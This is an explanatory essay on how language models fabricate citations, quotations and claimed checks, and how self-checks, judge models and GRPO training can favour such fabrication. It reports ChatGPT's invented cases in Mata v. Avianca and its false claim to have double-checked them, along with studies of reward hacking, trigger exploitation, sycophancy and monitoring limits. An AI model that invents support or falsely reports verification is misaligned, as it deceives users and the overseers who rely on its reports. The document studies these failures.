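# Fabricated justification in self-checking language models, and checks grounded in external sources

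## How language models check answers, and what counts as fabricated justification

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on the text so far. Developers and users also ask these models to judge answers, often ones that the same model wrote. This kind of checking takes few resources and works on questions for which nobody has written down the correct answer. But unlike an honest "I don't know", a model's wrong answer can include invented evidence, such as a court ruling that was never issued. A checker that sees only the text may count this evidence in the answer's favour.

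### Mata v. Avianca

An early and unusually well-documented example comes from a federal court in New York, and similar filings have since reached other courts. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca moved to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the treaty's two-year time limit. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), described how Schwartz's prompts went from "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" to "show me more cases", and how ChatGPT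 "complied by making them up". The brief of 1 March 2023 relied on several of these invented cases, most prominently *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the Legal System* (2023) reproduces the exchange from his affidavit. ChatGPT answered yes and repeated the citation. When Schwartz asked for its source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and wrote that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. In reply to a further question, it said that the other cases were real too.

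Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT to check itself. In his May affidavit, he implied that he had asked before at least one of his filings and that the answers had misled him. In his June declaration, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he asked only after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Judge Castel cited the changed account in finding bad faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that a false confirmation deceived anyone, though it is still good evidence of what ChatGPT produced when a user asked it to check itself.

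The second answer added nothing because no new material had entered the conversation except the question. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Willison objected that ChatGPT could not double-check, which means that the check it reported was also invented. A check provides evidence to the extent that its result would have been different if the facts had been different, and there is little reason to think that this one's would have been. Willison made the same request for a summary of *Varghese* several times in late May 2023. Although the case did not exist, ChatGPT sometimes wrote a realistic fake and sometimes apologised that it could find no details. A model's "yes" may deserve some weight where its training data covered the matter well, and a formal argument about information makes the limits of that weight precise.

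The checks that used sources outside the conversation were different because any of them could have found the case if it existed. Schwartz looked for the full decision and could not find it. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number belonged to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the printed citation led to a decision from a different court.

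### Generators, verifiers and the uses of a verdict

Automated checking has the same two roles. A generator produces an answer, and a verifier scores or accepts it. The verifier may be a rule, a program or a language model, and a language model used this way is called a judge. In a self-check, such as the one Schwartz tried, the same model fills both roles. In a source-based check, the verdict depends on material from outside the model, as the clerk's did.

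Rules are attractive where they apply, because a program can compare the final number in a calculation with a stored solution. But Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that rules take a long time to write, and that a simple one may fail to recognise that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" are the same answer. Judges can assess answers that have no stored solution, as may be the case for a legal memo. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write a judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes one or more candidate answers and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Some verifiers assess only the final answer and others assess each step of the reasoning, but neither format by itself gives the verifier access to a source. A judge can therefore go through a legal argument line by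 line and still have no way of telling whether a cited decision exists.

The simplest use of a verifier's verdicts is to choose among answers. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers to one question and the verifier keeps the one with the highest score. This helps if the verifier reliably scores good answers above bad ones, but otherwise a larger n gives it more chances to choose a bad one. If a generator invents a source in 5% of its answers, there is about a 56% chance that at least one of 16 independent answers will contain an invented source, and a verifier that favours invented sources will select such an answer for the user.

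A system can also give the generator its own answer and a criticism based on the verdict, then ask for a new version, perhaps several times. Schwartz's follow-up questions were a crude form of this. The reply kept the false claim and added a false account of having checked it.

Unlike selection and revision, reinforcement learning changes the model, using the verifier's score as a reward. The training program samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Because the score doesn't include the reason an answer did well, any feature that high-scoring answers share tends to become more frequent, whether or not the designers intended it.

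How high is high? Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, settles this by comparing answers to the same question with one another. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often sample many more answers per question with GRPO than with related methods, because the training signal comes entirely from comparing answers to the same question.

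Suppose that a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, like the verifier that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. A model that lacks the fact it is asked for writes eight answers. Six say "I don't know" and get 0, and two give a wrong answer with an invented citation and get 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each fabricated answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each honest one about −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards inventing citations and away from admitting ignorance. The push towards each accepted answer is stronger when fewer answers are accepted. One accepted answer among 64, the number that *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question, would have an advantage of about +7.9. This arithmetic shows only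 what follows if judges accept such answers, and whether they do is an empirical question.

GRPO limits the damage by capping the gain from any single update and penalising drift from a reference model. Training also can't reinforce a fabrication unless one appears in the samples. If all eight answers had been "I don't know", their rewards would have been equal and the comparison would have favoured none of them. The damage is worse when the verifier scores only the finished answer, because every token in that answer then gets the same advantage, and training reinforces the invented citation as much as the sentence it supports.

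Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that supplies the reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted it to measure. *DeepSeekMath* explored one partial defence, retraining the reward model as the generator changes, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the updated generator. The reward model's training labels came from a rule based on whether answers were correct, so retraining still used outside facts, which a judge retrained on its own opinions would lack.

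### Hallucination, fabrication, error and lying

Researchers do not agree on a definition of hallucination. *HAD* (2025) uses the word for output that seems credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the supplied context. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) define it as inaccurate internal modelling of the world that a user can observe, so an evaluator must specify the reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a document to be summarised. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter definition that counts only confident incorrect responses. Under this definition, a model that says it is unsure is not hallucinating, even if a benchmark marks it wrong. Of the 24 researchers who answered their survey, 23 agreed that confident errors should be distinguished from errors where the model says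 it is unsure, and 4 said their own work had done so.

The stricter definition is the useful one here, because the worry about self-checking is that it may replace honest uncertainty with confident falsehood. Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and found that the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A filter built on a detector that mixes up the two would tend to discard honest answers before confidently wrong ones.

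They then sorted the confident errors by rewording each question without adding hints. If some rewording brings out the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the answers never express doubt, it is a "confabulation". About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels, though trying more could always reclassify a confabulation as an illusion. Existing remedies worked far better on illusions than on confabulations. The same seems likely for self-checks, because asking again can only retrieve facts that the model has stored.

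Fabricated justification concerns the support for an answer more than the answer itself. It is support that does not exist or did not happen, and a correct answer can carry it, as when a model gives the right year for a treaty and credits a book that nobody wrote. It comes in several forms:

- An invented citation, such as *Varghese*.
- An invented quotation. The text of *Varghese* quotes a passage from *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.
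- An invented action, such as "I ran the code and all the tests passed" from a model that ran nothing. ChatGPT's "double-checking" belongs here.
- An invented reasoning step, such as "substituting x = 7 into the second equation confirms the result" where the substitution fails.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that 42% concerned claims about the world. Far fewer tested where a model's information came from or what the model can do. The citation fabrication rates that the survey collects from earlier studies range from 6% to over 90%, so no single figure describes language models in general.

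A plain error, such as dating a real ruling to the wrong year, involves no invented support. Some cases are harder to classify. *Varghese* cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. The real *Zicherman* is in volume 516 of a different series, but the Supreme Court decided it in 1996 and it does not discuss the bankruptcy point. The citation is better counted as fabrication than as a garbled memory, because no decision with that court, date and content ever existed. *Varghese* also cites *In re Rimstat*, with the correct name and citation, but that decision concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct. This is a misgrounded citation, a real work that does not support the claim attached to it.

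Saying that a model lied is a claim about its internal workings. Willison called ChatGPT's statement about the databases "a flat out lie", but then explained it as the statistically likely continuation of the conversation, since people who are asked if they are sure so often reply that they double-checked. If that explanation is right, the statement need not have been a lie. According to Shi and colleagues, strategic deception requires three things: an objective that the system pursues, a representation that misleading someone serves that objective, and a choice of output on that basis. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, training may have rewarded it for agreeing, or the claim may serve some aim such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence reads the same in every case, so distinguishing them takes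 further evidence, such as whether the behaviour changes with the incentives or what probes of the model's internal activity find. Even a probe showing that the model encodes the correct answer would not be enough, because that can also happen when a false output is a side effect of training. Strategic deception should also leave a representation of what the other party believes. Nobody has evidence of this kind about the *Mata* exchange, so "fabrication" is the safer word because it implies nothing about intent.

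### Deference to the user and to earlier text

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Shi and colleagues trace it to training that reinforced agreement. Deference to its own earlier text can also lead a model to agree without justification, but the answer then follows what the model has already written rather than what the user seems to believe.

Sycophancy and a tendency to defend its own answers would lead a model to respond differently when the user starts to doubt. Schwartz's early prompts asked ChatGPT to argue one side and find cases for it, so its invention of those cases could look like sycophancy. His later questions, such as "Are the other cases you provided fake", seemed to invite a retraction, but ChatGPT stood by its cases. Kim and colleagues mention a related tendency in step-by-step reasoning, where models "snowball" an early mistake by elaborating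 on it when they should go back. A single conversation cannot settle which tendency was at work, since a lawyer who had already filed a brief might have been hoping to hear that the cases were real. An experiment could, by holding the answer and the user's attitude fixed and varying only whether the conversation presents the answer as the model's own. The distinction matters because training a model to resist pressure from users might well make it defend its own inventions more firmly.

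### Looking supported and having support

In his June declaration, Schwartz said the cases had "various indicia of reliability", including captions, judges' names from the correct locations, and detailed facts. These are all properties of the text, and a check that weighs them measures how well supported an answer looks. Such a check can still catch some fabrications. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The case opens as a claim for wrongful death and turns into the complaint of a man whom an airline had refused to let board, and his bankruptcy moves from Chapter 7 to Chapter 13 without explanation. A careful reader could have noticed these problems without looking anything up, and perhaps a good judge model could have too. But this kind of check works only on clumsy fabrications and becomes less effective as models write more coherently, while a search for the docket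 number works equally well on a polished fake.

A citation can be false even when the case exists. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts false legal citations into five categories. A database lookup can catch nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Catching the others, which include misquotation and citing a real case for a proposition it does not support, requires the text of the opinion. Schwartz had found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, and both were real. Castel found that, with one exception and one partial exception, the real decisions in the brief did not support the points it cited them for.

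## Why a check without outside evidence can favour fabrication

A verifier that judges answers by how well supported they look will accept some fabrications. If it rejects honest abstentions more often than fabrications, it can raise the rate of fabrication even if it also favours correct answers.

### How selection changes the mix of answers

Suppose a generator answers one question many times and a verifier filters the results. Let pᵢ be the share of answers of type i, and aᵢ the rate at which the verifier accepts that type. A fraction pᵢaᵢ of all the answers are of type i and pass the filter, so the share of type i among accepted answers is

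pᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ.

The verifier accepts wrong answers of type i at a rate aᵢ, its false acceptance rate for that type. The propensity pᵢ is the rate at which the model produces such answers before training. The exposure is the product pᵢaᵢ.

In an invented example, a generator answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, says it does not know 65% of the time, and gives a wrong answer with fabricated support the other 30%. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the abstentions and 80% of the fabrications. These make up 0.045, 0.13 and 0.24 of all responses, so the verifier accepts 0.415 in total. Among accepted responses, the share of fabrications rises from 30% to about 58% (0.24/0.415), while abstentions fall from 65% to 31%. Correct answers rise from 5% to 11%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see it double and might well conclude that the filter was working.

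If the developer trains the generator to reproduce the accepted mix and applies the same verifier again, each round scales every type's share in proportion to its acceptance rate. After k rounds, the shares are proportional to pᵢaᵢᵏ.

| Rounds of selection | Correct | Abstention | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 1 | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| 3 | 19% | 3% | 79% |
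| 10 | 35% | under 1% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | under 1% | 36% |

Abstention has almost disappeared after three rounds. Fabrication peaks at about the same point. Correct answers then slowly replace it because the verifier accepts them slightly more often, but they take 16 rounds to become more common than fabrications. Even this recovery depends on generous assumptions. If the verifier accepted correct and fabricated answers at the same rate, fabrications would outnumber correct answers six to one however long the process ran. If the generator never produced the correct answer, fabrication would approach 100%.

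Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use the same formula to choose among chains of reasoning. They sample in proportion to P·V^α, where P is the generator's probability for a chain, V is the verifier's score and α sets how strongly the verifier counts. Raising α has the same effect as adding rounds in the table. They also describe the best case for selection, in which V equals the true probability that a chain is correct and α = 1 yields exactly the generator's distribution over correct chains. But "I don't know" is never a correct answer in this sense, so even a perfectly calibrated verifier would remove every abstention. This does not arise in their experiments, where every question has a definite answer. They warn that search methods which keep only the highest-scoring partial answers can amplify a verifier's errors.

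The share of fabrications rises whenever the verifier accepts them at a higher rate than it accepts everything else on average. In the example that average is 25%, so the verifier would have to accept fewer than 25% of the fabrications to reduce their share, and only about 10% to halve it. If it still accepted 80% of the fabrications, it would have to accept more than 79% of the abstentions to reduce the fabrications' share. Lowering all three acceptance rates by the same factor does not change the share, because the factor cancels out of the formula. Halving them still gives 58%, and the developer has to generate twice as many answers to end up with the same number of accepted ones.

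### Random and systematic errors

Counting abstentions as not correct, the verifier in the example wrongly accepts about 39% of the answers that are not correct. If it made the same number of errors but spread them evenly over abstentions and fabrications, fabrications would be 28% of the accepted answers, slightly below their starting share. The rise to 58% comes entirely from the errors falling disproportionately on fabrications.

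Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, draw the distinction this way. An error is random if, given whether the answer is correct, it does not depend on the question or the response. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With random errors, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, only the difference between the two matters:

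J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among recurring ways of answering. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and noise mainly slows the process. If J is zero, the mix of right and wrong answers drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise found the same boundary at zero.

Models can learn despite a lot of random noise in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Tolerance to noise depends on the model and the training set-up as well as on J.

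J is also a poor guide when abstention is possible. In the worked example, J is about +0.51 if an abstention counts as a wrong answer. If an honest abstention counts as acceptable, the verifier accepts only 25% of acceptable answers and 80% of unacceptable ones, so J is −0.55. Neither figure is a forecast, because the theory assumes random errors and these are systematic. Still, the sign of J depends on whether the designer counts an honest "I don't know" as acceptable.

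A checker's systematic errors are more dangerous when the generator can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, built arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly rewarded particular words. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. With the opening word "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. An invented citation could also act as a trigger, because a generator can attach one to almost any answer. Wrong entries in an answer key reduce accuracy more gradually, because the model cannot exploit them.

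### What a second look can add

Willison's objection that ChatGPT could not double-check its own citation has a more exact form. Let W be the fact at issue, such as whether a court issued a certain ruling. Let q be the question and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The generator computes an answer from q, θ and some random sampling, and the self-check computes a verdict v from q, the answer, θ and more random sampling. Once q and θ are fixed, neither step depends on W. Hence

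I(W; v | q, θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine two worlds with identical training data, and an obscure ruling that exists in only one of them. The weights are the same in both, so the self-check accepts a citation of the ruling equally often in both. A document D retrieved from the court's records may differ between the worlds, so I(W; D | q, θ) can be greater than zero. It need not be, since a search may miss the ruling or return the wrong page.

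The argument is only that a self-check cannot add information to what the question and the weights already contain. The weights hold a great deal of information about the world, and a user who cannot read them can still learn something from a verdict. An important objection is that the first pass may not have used everything in the weights, and that some answers are easier to check than to produce.

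In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, for example, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it could not generate a single valid route itself. The question includes the network, so the model can check a proposed route without any further facts. However, it learned how to check routes from training examples whose correct labels came from outside the model.

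Facts about the world are a harder case, but the objection partly holds there too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 made-up facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and at some stages they verified facts well above chance while generating almost none correctly. GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If it checked its own answers equally well, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 50% to about 87%, according to the selection formula.

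That is a big "if". The incorrect scores came from the researchers, whereas in a self-check they come from the model, which has already given them enough probability to write them. A theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) helps to show the difference. Roughly, a model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the rate at which a classifier built from the same model confuses valid and invalid statements. The result assumes error-free training data, far more possible errors than valid answers, and a model whose probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. The invalid statements in its test are random errors, so the lower error rate for classifying, which seems to support the objection, may not carry over to a self-check. The classifier also calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, so it accepts any falsehood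 that the model is fairly likely to write.

Self-checking also fails on facts that appeared too rarely in the training data, where a check is most needed but the model has the least information to draw on. Davidson and colleagues found that models with too little exposure to a fact could neither produce nor verify it. They also tested commercial models on winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, and none became fully reliable at both tasks for any year of the draw. Kalai and colleagues give a related lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

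More reasoning does not supply the missing facts either. Raising the reasoning effort of the models that Davidson and colleagues tested did not meaningfully change their accuracy at generating facts or their overall performance at verifying them. It made the OpenAI models more inclined to accept both correct and incorrect statements, but had the opposite effect on Google's Gemini 3. When the researchers retrained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but often still confirmed the old one too. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, often declined to state facts it did not have but was less cautious when verifying them, so a self-check by such a model could undo the caution of its first answer.

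How much a model gains from its own verdicts also depends on its size. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), small or early models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing under nearly every method of checking, even though they got a fair number of answers right. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. So the objection is right that self-checks can help capable models. This is consistent with the information argument, which rules out self-checks helping with facts the weights never stored.

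Training a model on rewards it generates itself can improve its answers, but those rewards can become less accurate as training continues. One common scheme samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. In results that Gupta and Joshi collect, this raised a mathematics model's score on a hard competition from 12.9% to 40.2% without an answer key. In a longer run of the same kind, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. Majority agreement can pick out an answer that the model usually reaches, but it cannot correct an error that most of the samples share. Adding a little outside checking, by rewarding the majority answer only if a formal proof supported it, brought the average score to 35.40, close to the 35.56 from training with the true answers.

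### Formal proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean reject fabricated steps without outside evidence, which seems at first to contradict the information argument. Lean's verdict depends only on the text it is given, but its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In the selection formula, the acceptance rate for fabricated steps is therefore effectively zero, so selection removes them however often the generator writes them.

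This is because the text already contains the information needed to answer the question. A verifier can tell whether a proof follows from stated rules by examining the proof and the rules, just as it can tell whether a route through a network is valid by examining the network. To tell whether the rulings cited in a legal brief exist, it needs information from outside the brief. The important distinction is whether the verifier's material contains the answer to its question, and reading a document is one way to add missing facts to that material.

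Lean certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi note. One audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements so empty that proving them meant little and statements that no one could prove. A system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them was right in 84.5% of the cases it accepted. The proofs were sound, so a wrong acceptance points to the translation, which needs a separate check that compares the formal statement with the meaning of the question.

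### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The verifier in the worked example accepts fabrications too readily and rejects most abstentions. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks also reject most abstentions. They consider any grader that gives either 1 point or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention. If a model has probability c of earning the point, its expected score is c for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever c is above zero. Their result assumes that the model maximises its expected score under a known grading rule, with uncertainty about which answers will earn the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank an abstention below a passable answer containing fabrications.

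*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Training a model to do well on right-or-wrong tests favours such guesses, because a guessed date has about one chance in 365 of scoring and an abstention has none.

Their remedy is a penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. The expected score from answering is

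c − (1 − c)k,

which is above zero when c > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for k, which gives k = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% for 9 points. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in the instructions for each question. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it abstains, whereas a hidden penalty forces a compromise between answering too much and too little.

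The penalty works only if the grader recognises wrong answers. If the grader is unreliable, answering scores better than abstaining whenever the probability of being accepted, rather than of being correct, exceeds t. If a grader accepts every correct answer and 80% of fabrications, a model with no chance of being right would score better by fabricating than by abstaining at any threshold below 80%. At a threshold of 90%, a model with a 50% chance of being right would break even, because its chance of acceptance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

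Giving the generator a search tool does not remove the incentive either, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful. A remedy therefore has to change what the verifier rewards as well as what the generator can read.

### What training records cannot reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that developers cannot, in general, notice these errors by watching training closely. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Their analysis keeps the verifier fixed and assumes that it accepts every correct response, so its only errors are accepting wrong responses. The analysis also replaces the noisy steps of real training with a smooth, exact climb towards higher reward.

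Under these assumptions the acceptance rate can only rise, but the share of errors among accepted responses can rise with it. That share rises when the sum of two terms is positive. The first, called hack bias, reflects how much accepted errors already contribute to the reward. It is never negative and, other things being equal, grows as errors become more common. The second, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough it can keep the share of errors from rising. Correctness falls when the loss from a rising share of errors outweighs the gain from rising acceptance.

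Like the two-worlds argument above, the proof about detection compares two cases. All the accepted responses are correct in one, and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training record, which contains every prompt, response, verdict and update, has the same distribution in both. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the cases apart. Even if some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the record does not show which ones. No adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without risking correct responses, because an adjustment that helps under one labelling of responses as right or wrong does harm when the labels are swapped.

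These results are about guarantees. Someone who knows the subject may still spot an error by reading the responses, but that person is using information about correctness that the verifier did not supply. Moya and colleagues study audits, which provide such information by revealing whether particular accepted responses are correct. Their method uses the audits to lower the probability of known errors, and removes any part of this correction that would slow the rise in acceptance. Total acceptance then rises at the same rate as before, so the probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses. The theorem requires the audits to cover all the accepted errors that the model produces, and the correction to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

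One experiment tested the idea on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model started from demonstrations, half of which gave the correct answer and half of which copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter still gave 95.2%.

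The result without audits is worse than the selection formula predicts. The verifier accepted correct answers and copied hints equally, so selection alone would have left them equally common. But training changes weights that all the responses share, so an easier behaviour may spread faster than a harder one that earns the same reward. The formula is best read as a guide to the pressure a verifier applies, because the final mix of responses also depends on what the model learns most easily.

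It is unclear how much auditing other tasks would need. In the experiments with trigger words, Egashira and colleagues had to use a trusted checker on every second training step to prevent collapse, and the model still produced the trigger. The digit task was unusually well suited to auditing, because the researchers could compute the right answer and the model had one obvious way to cheat. Auditing legal citations would mean looking up and reading each case.

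### Hallucination and sycophancy as one problem

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account of why fabrication might persist, in which the learner misunderstands the reward. In its model of hallucination, an agent chooses between a truthful response and a fluent falsehood. A reward model approves the truthful response with probability p_T and the false one with probability p_F. The agent tries to win approval, but it assumes that the two probabilities must add up to 1. It can therefore believe that either response usually wins approval, but not that both do. The same equations describe sycophancy if the two responses are instead disagreeing honestly and agreeing with a mistaken user.

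The agent fits its belief to the results of its own choices. If it gives the false response a fraction π of the time, its estimate of how often fluency wins approval settles at

θ = πp_F + (1 − π)(1 − p_T),

and it prefers the false response when θ is above one half. Truthfulness is the only stable behaviour when p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below it. If both are above 0.5, either behaviour can sustain itself. With p_T at 0.9 and p_F at 0.8, for instance, an agent that fabricates more than about 57% of the time sees enough approval to keep fabricating, although the truth would serve it better. If both are below 0.5, each choice disappoints and the agent moves back and forth. An agent that could estimate the two probabilities separately would choose the truth whenever p_T was greater than p_F.

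Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model responded to users' factual errors over 50 turns, and its prompt included the outcomes of its last ten choices. The researchers varied how often honest and sycophantic replies were approved. The models mostly settled on honesty where the theory predicted it. Their behaviour varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and they switched between honest and sycophantic replies most often when both rates were low.

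These tests support the theory less than the close match might suggest. A model that simply changed its answers after disapproval would switch in the same way, without any belief that truth and fluency are opposites. The weights never changed during the tests, so the results show how models respond to a record of rewards in a prompt, and training may affect models differently. The tests also used a sycophancy scenario, and the argument for extending the results to fabrication is that the same equations describe both. Under GRPO, if a group contains both truthful and fabricated answers, training should favour the truthful ones as long as they are approved more often, whatever the two approval rates add up to. The trap is more plausible where one kind of answer has become so common that the samples seldom include the other.

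## Do language model judges accept invented support?

The worked example in which selection favoured fabrication assumed a verifier that accepts 80% of fabrications but only 20% of honest abstentions. To test whether real judges have this bias, researchers have kept the judge, the question and the substance of the answer fixed, and changed only how well supported the answer looks. Any change in the verdict must then come from the edit or from chance.

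### Invented references

In an early test, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured twelve biases in six judges. One was authority bias, the tendency to trust a statement more because it seems to come from an authority. For 150 pairs of answers, they had GPT-4 Turbo invent a book reference, a quotation from a famous person or a web address to add to an answer. Each judge picked the better answer before and after the addition. The judges could not look anything up, and their instructions listed "depth" and "level of detail" among the qualities to consider.

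The main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the addition. The judges ran with some randomness, so they sometimes changed a verdict even on an unedited pair. The robustness rate should therefore be compared with how often each judge repeated its verdict on an unedited pair.

| Judge | Same verdict, unedited pair | Same verdict, invented reference added | Difference (points) |
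|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The effect on ChatGPT and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. The differences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance, given that there were 150 pairs. Web addresses changed fewer verdicts than books or quotations did for every judge.

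It is less clear that the judges were deferring to authority. Ye and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant remark to the judge's instructions, such as that one assistant loves eating pasta. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in 79.0% of cases, almost the same rate as with invented references, and the two rates were nearly as close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-72B. The remark went in a different place from the references, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, some of the verdicts may have changed because the judges are sensitive to any edit.

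The robustness rate also counts a verdict that moves away from the answer with the reference the same as one that moves towards it. Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect of a fake reference with a question about whether extreme poverty has fallen. GPT-3.5 Turbo first preferred an answer that explained why people misjudge the trend. After the researchers added a made-up web address to the other answer, it chose that one and praised its "specific statistics from the World Bank". They describe the judge as citing the fake reference, but its explanation doesn't mention the address, and the statistics were already in the answer before the edit. This judge also reversed about 9% of its verdicts on unedited pairs, so a single reversal is weak evidence that the address changed the verdict.

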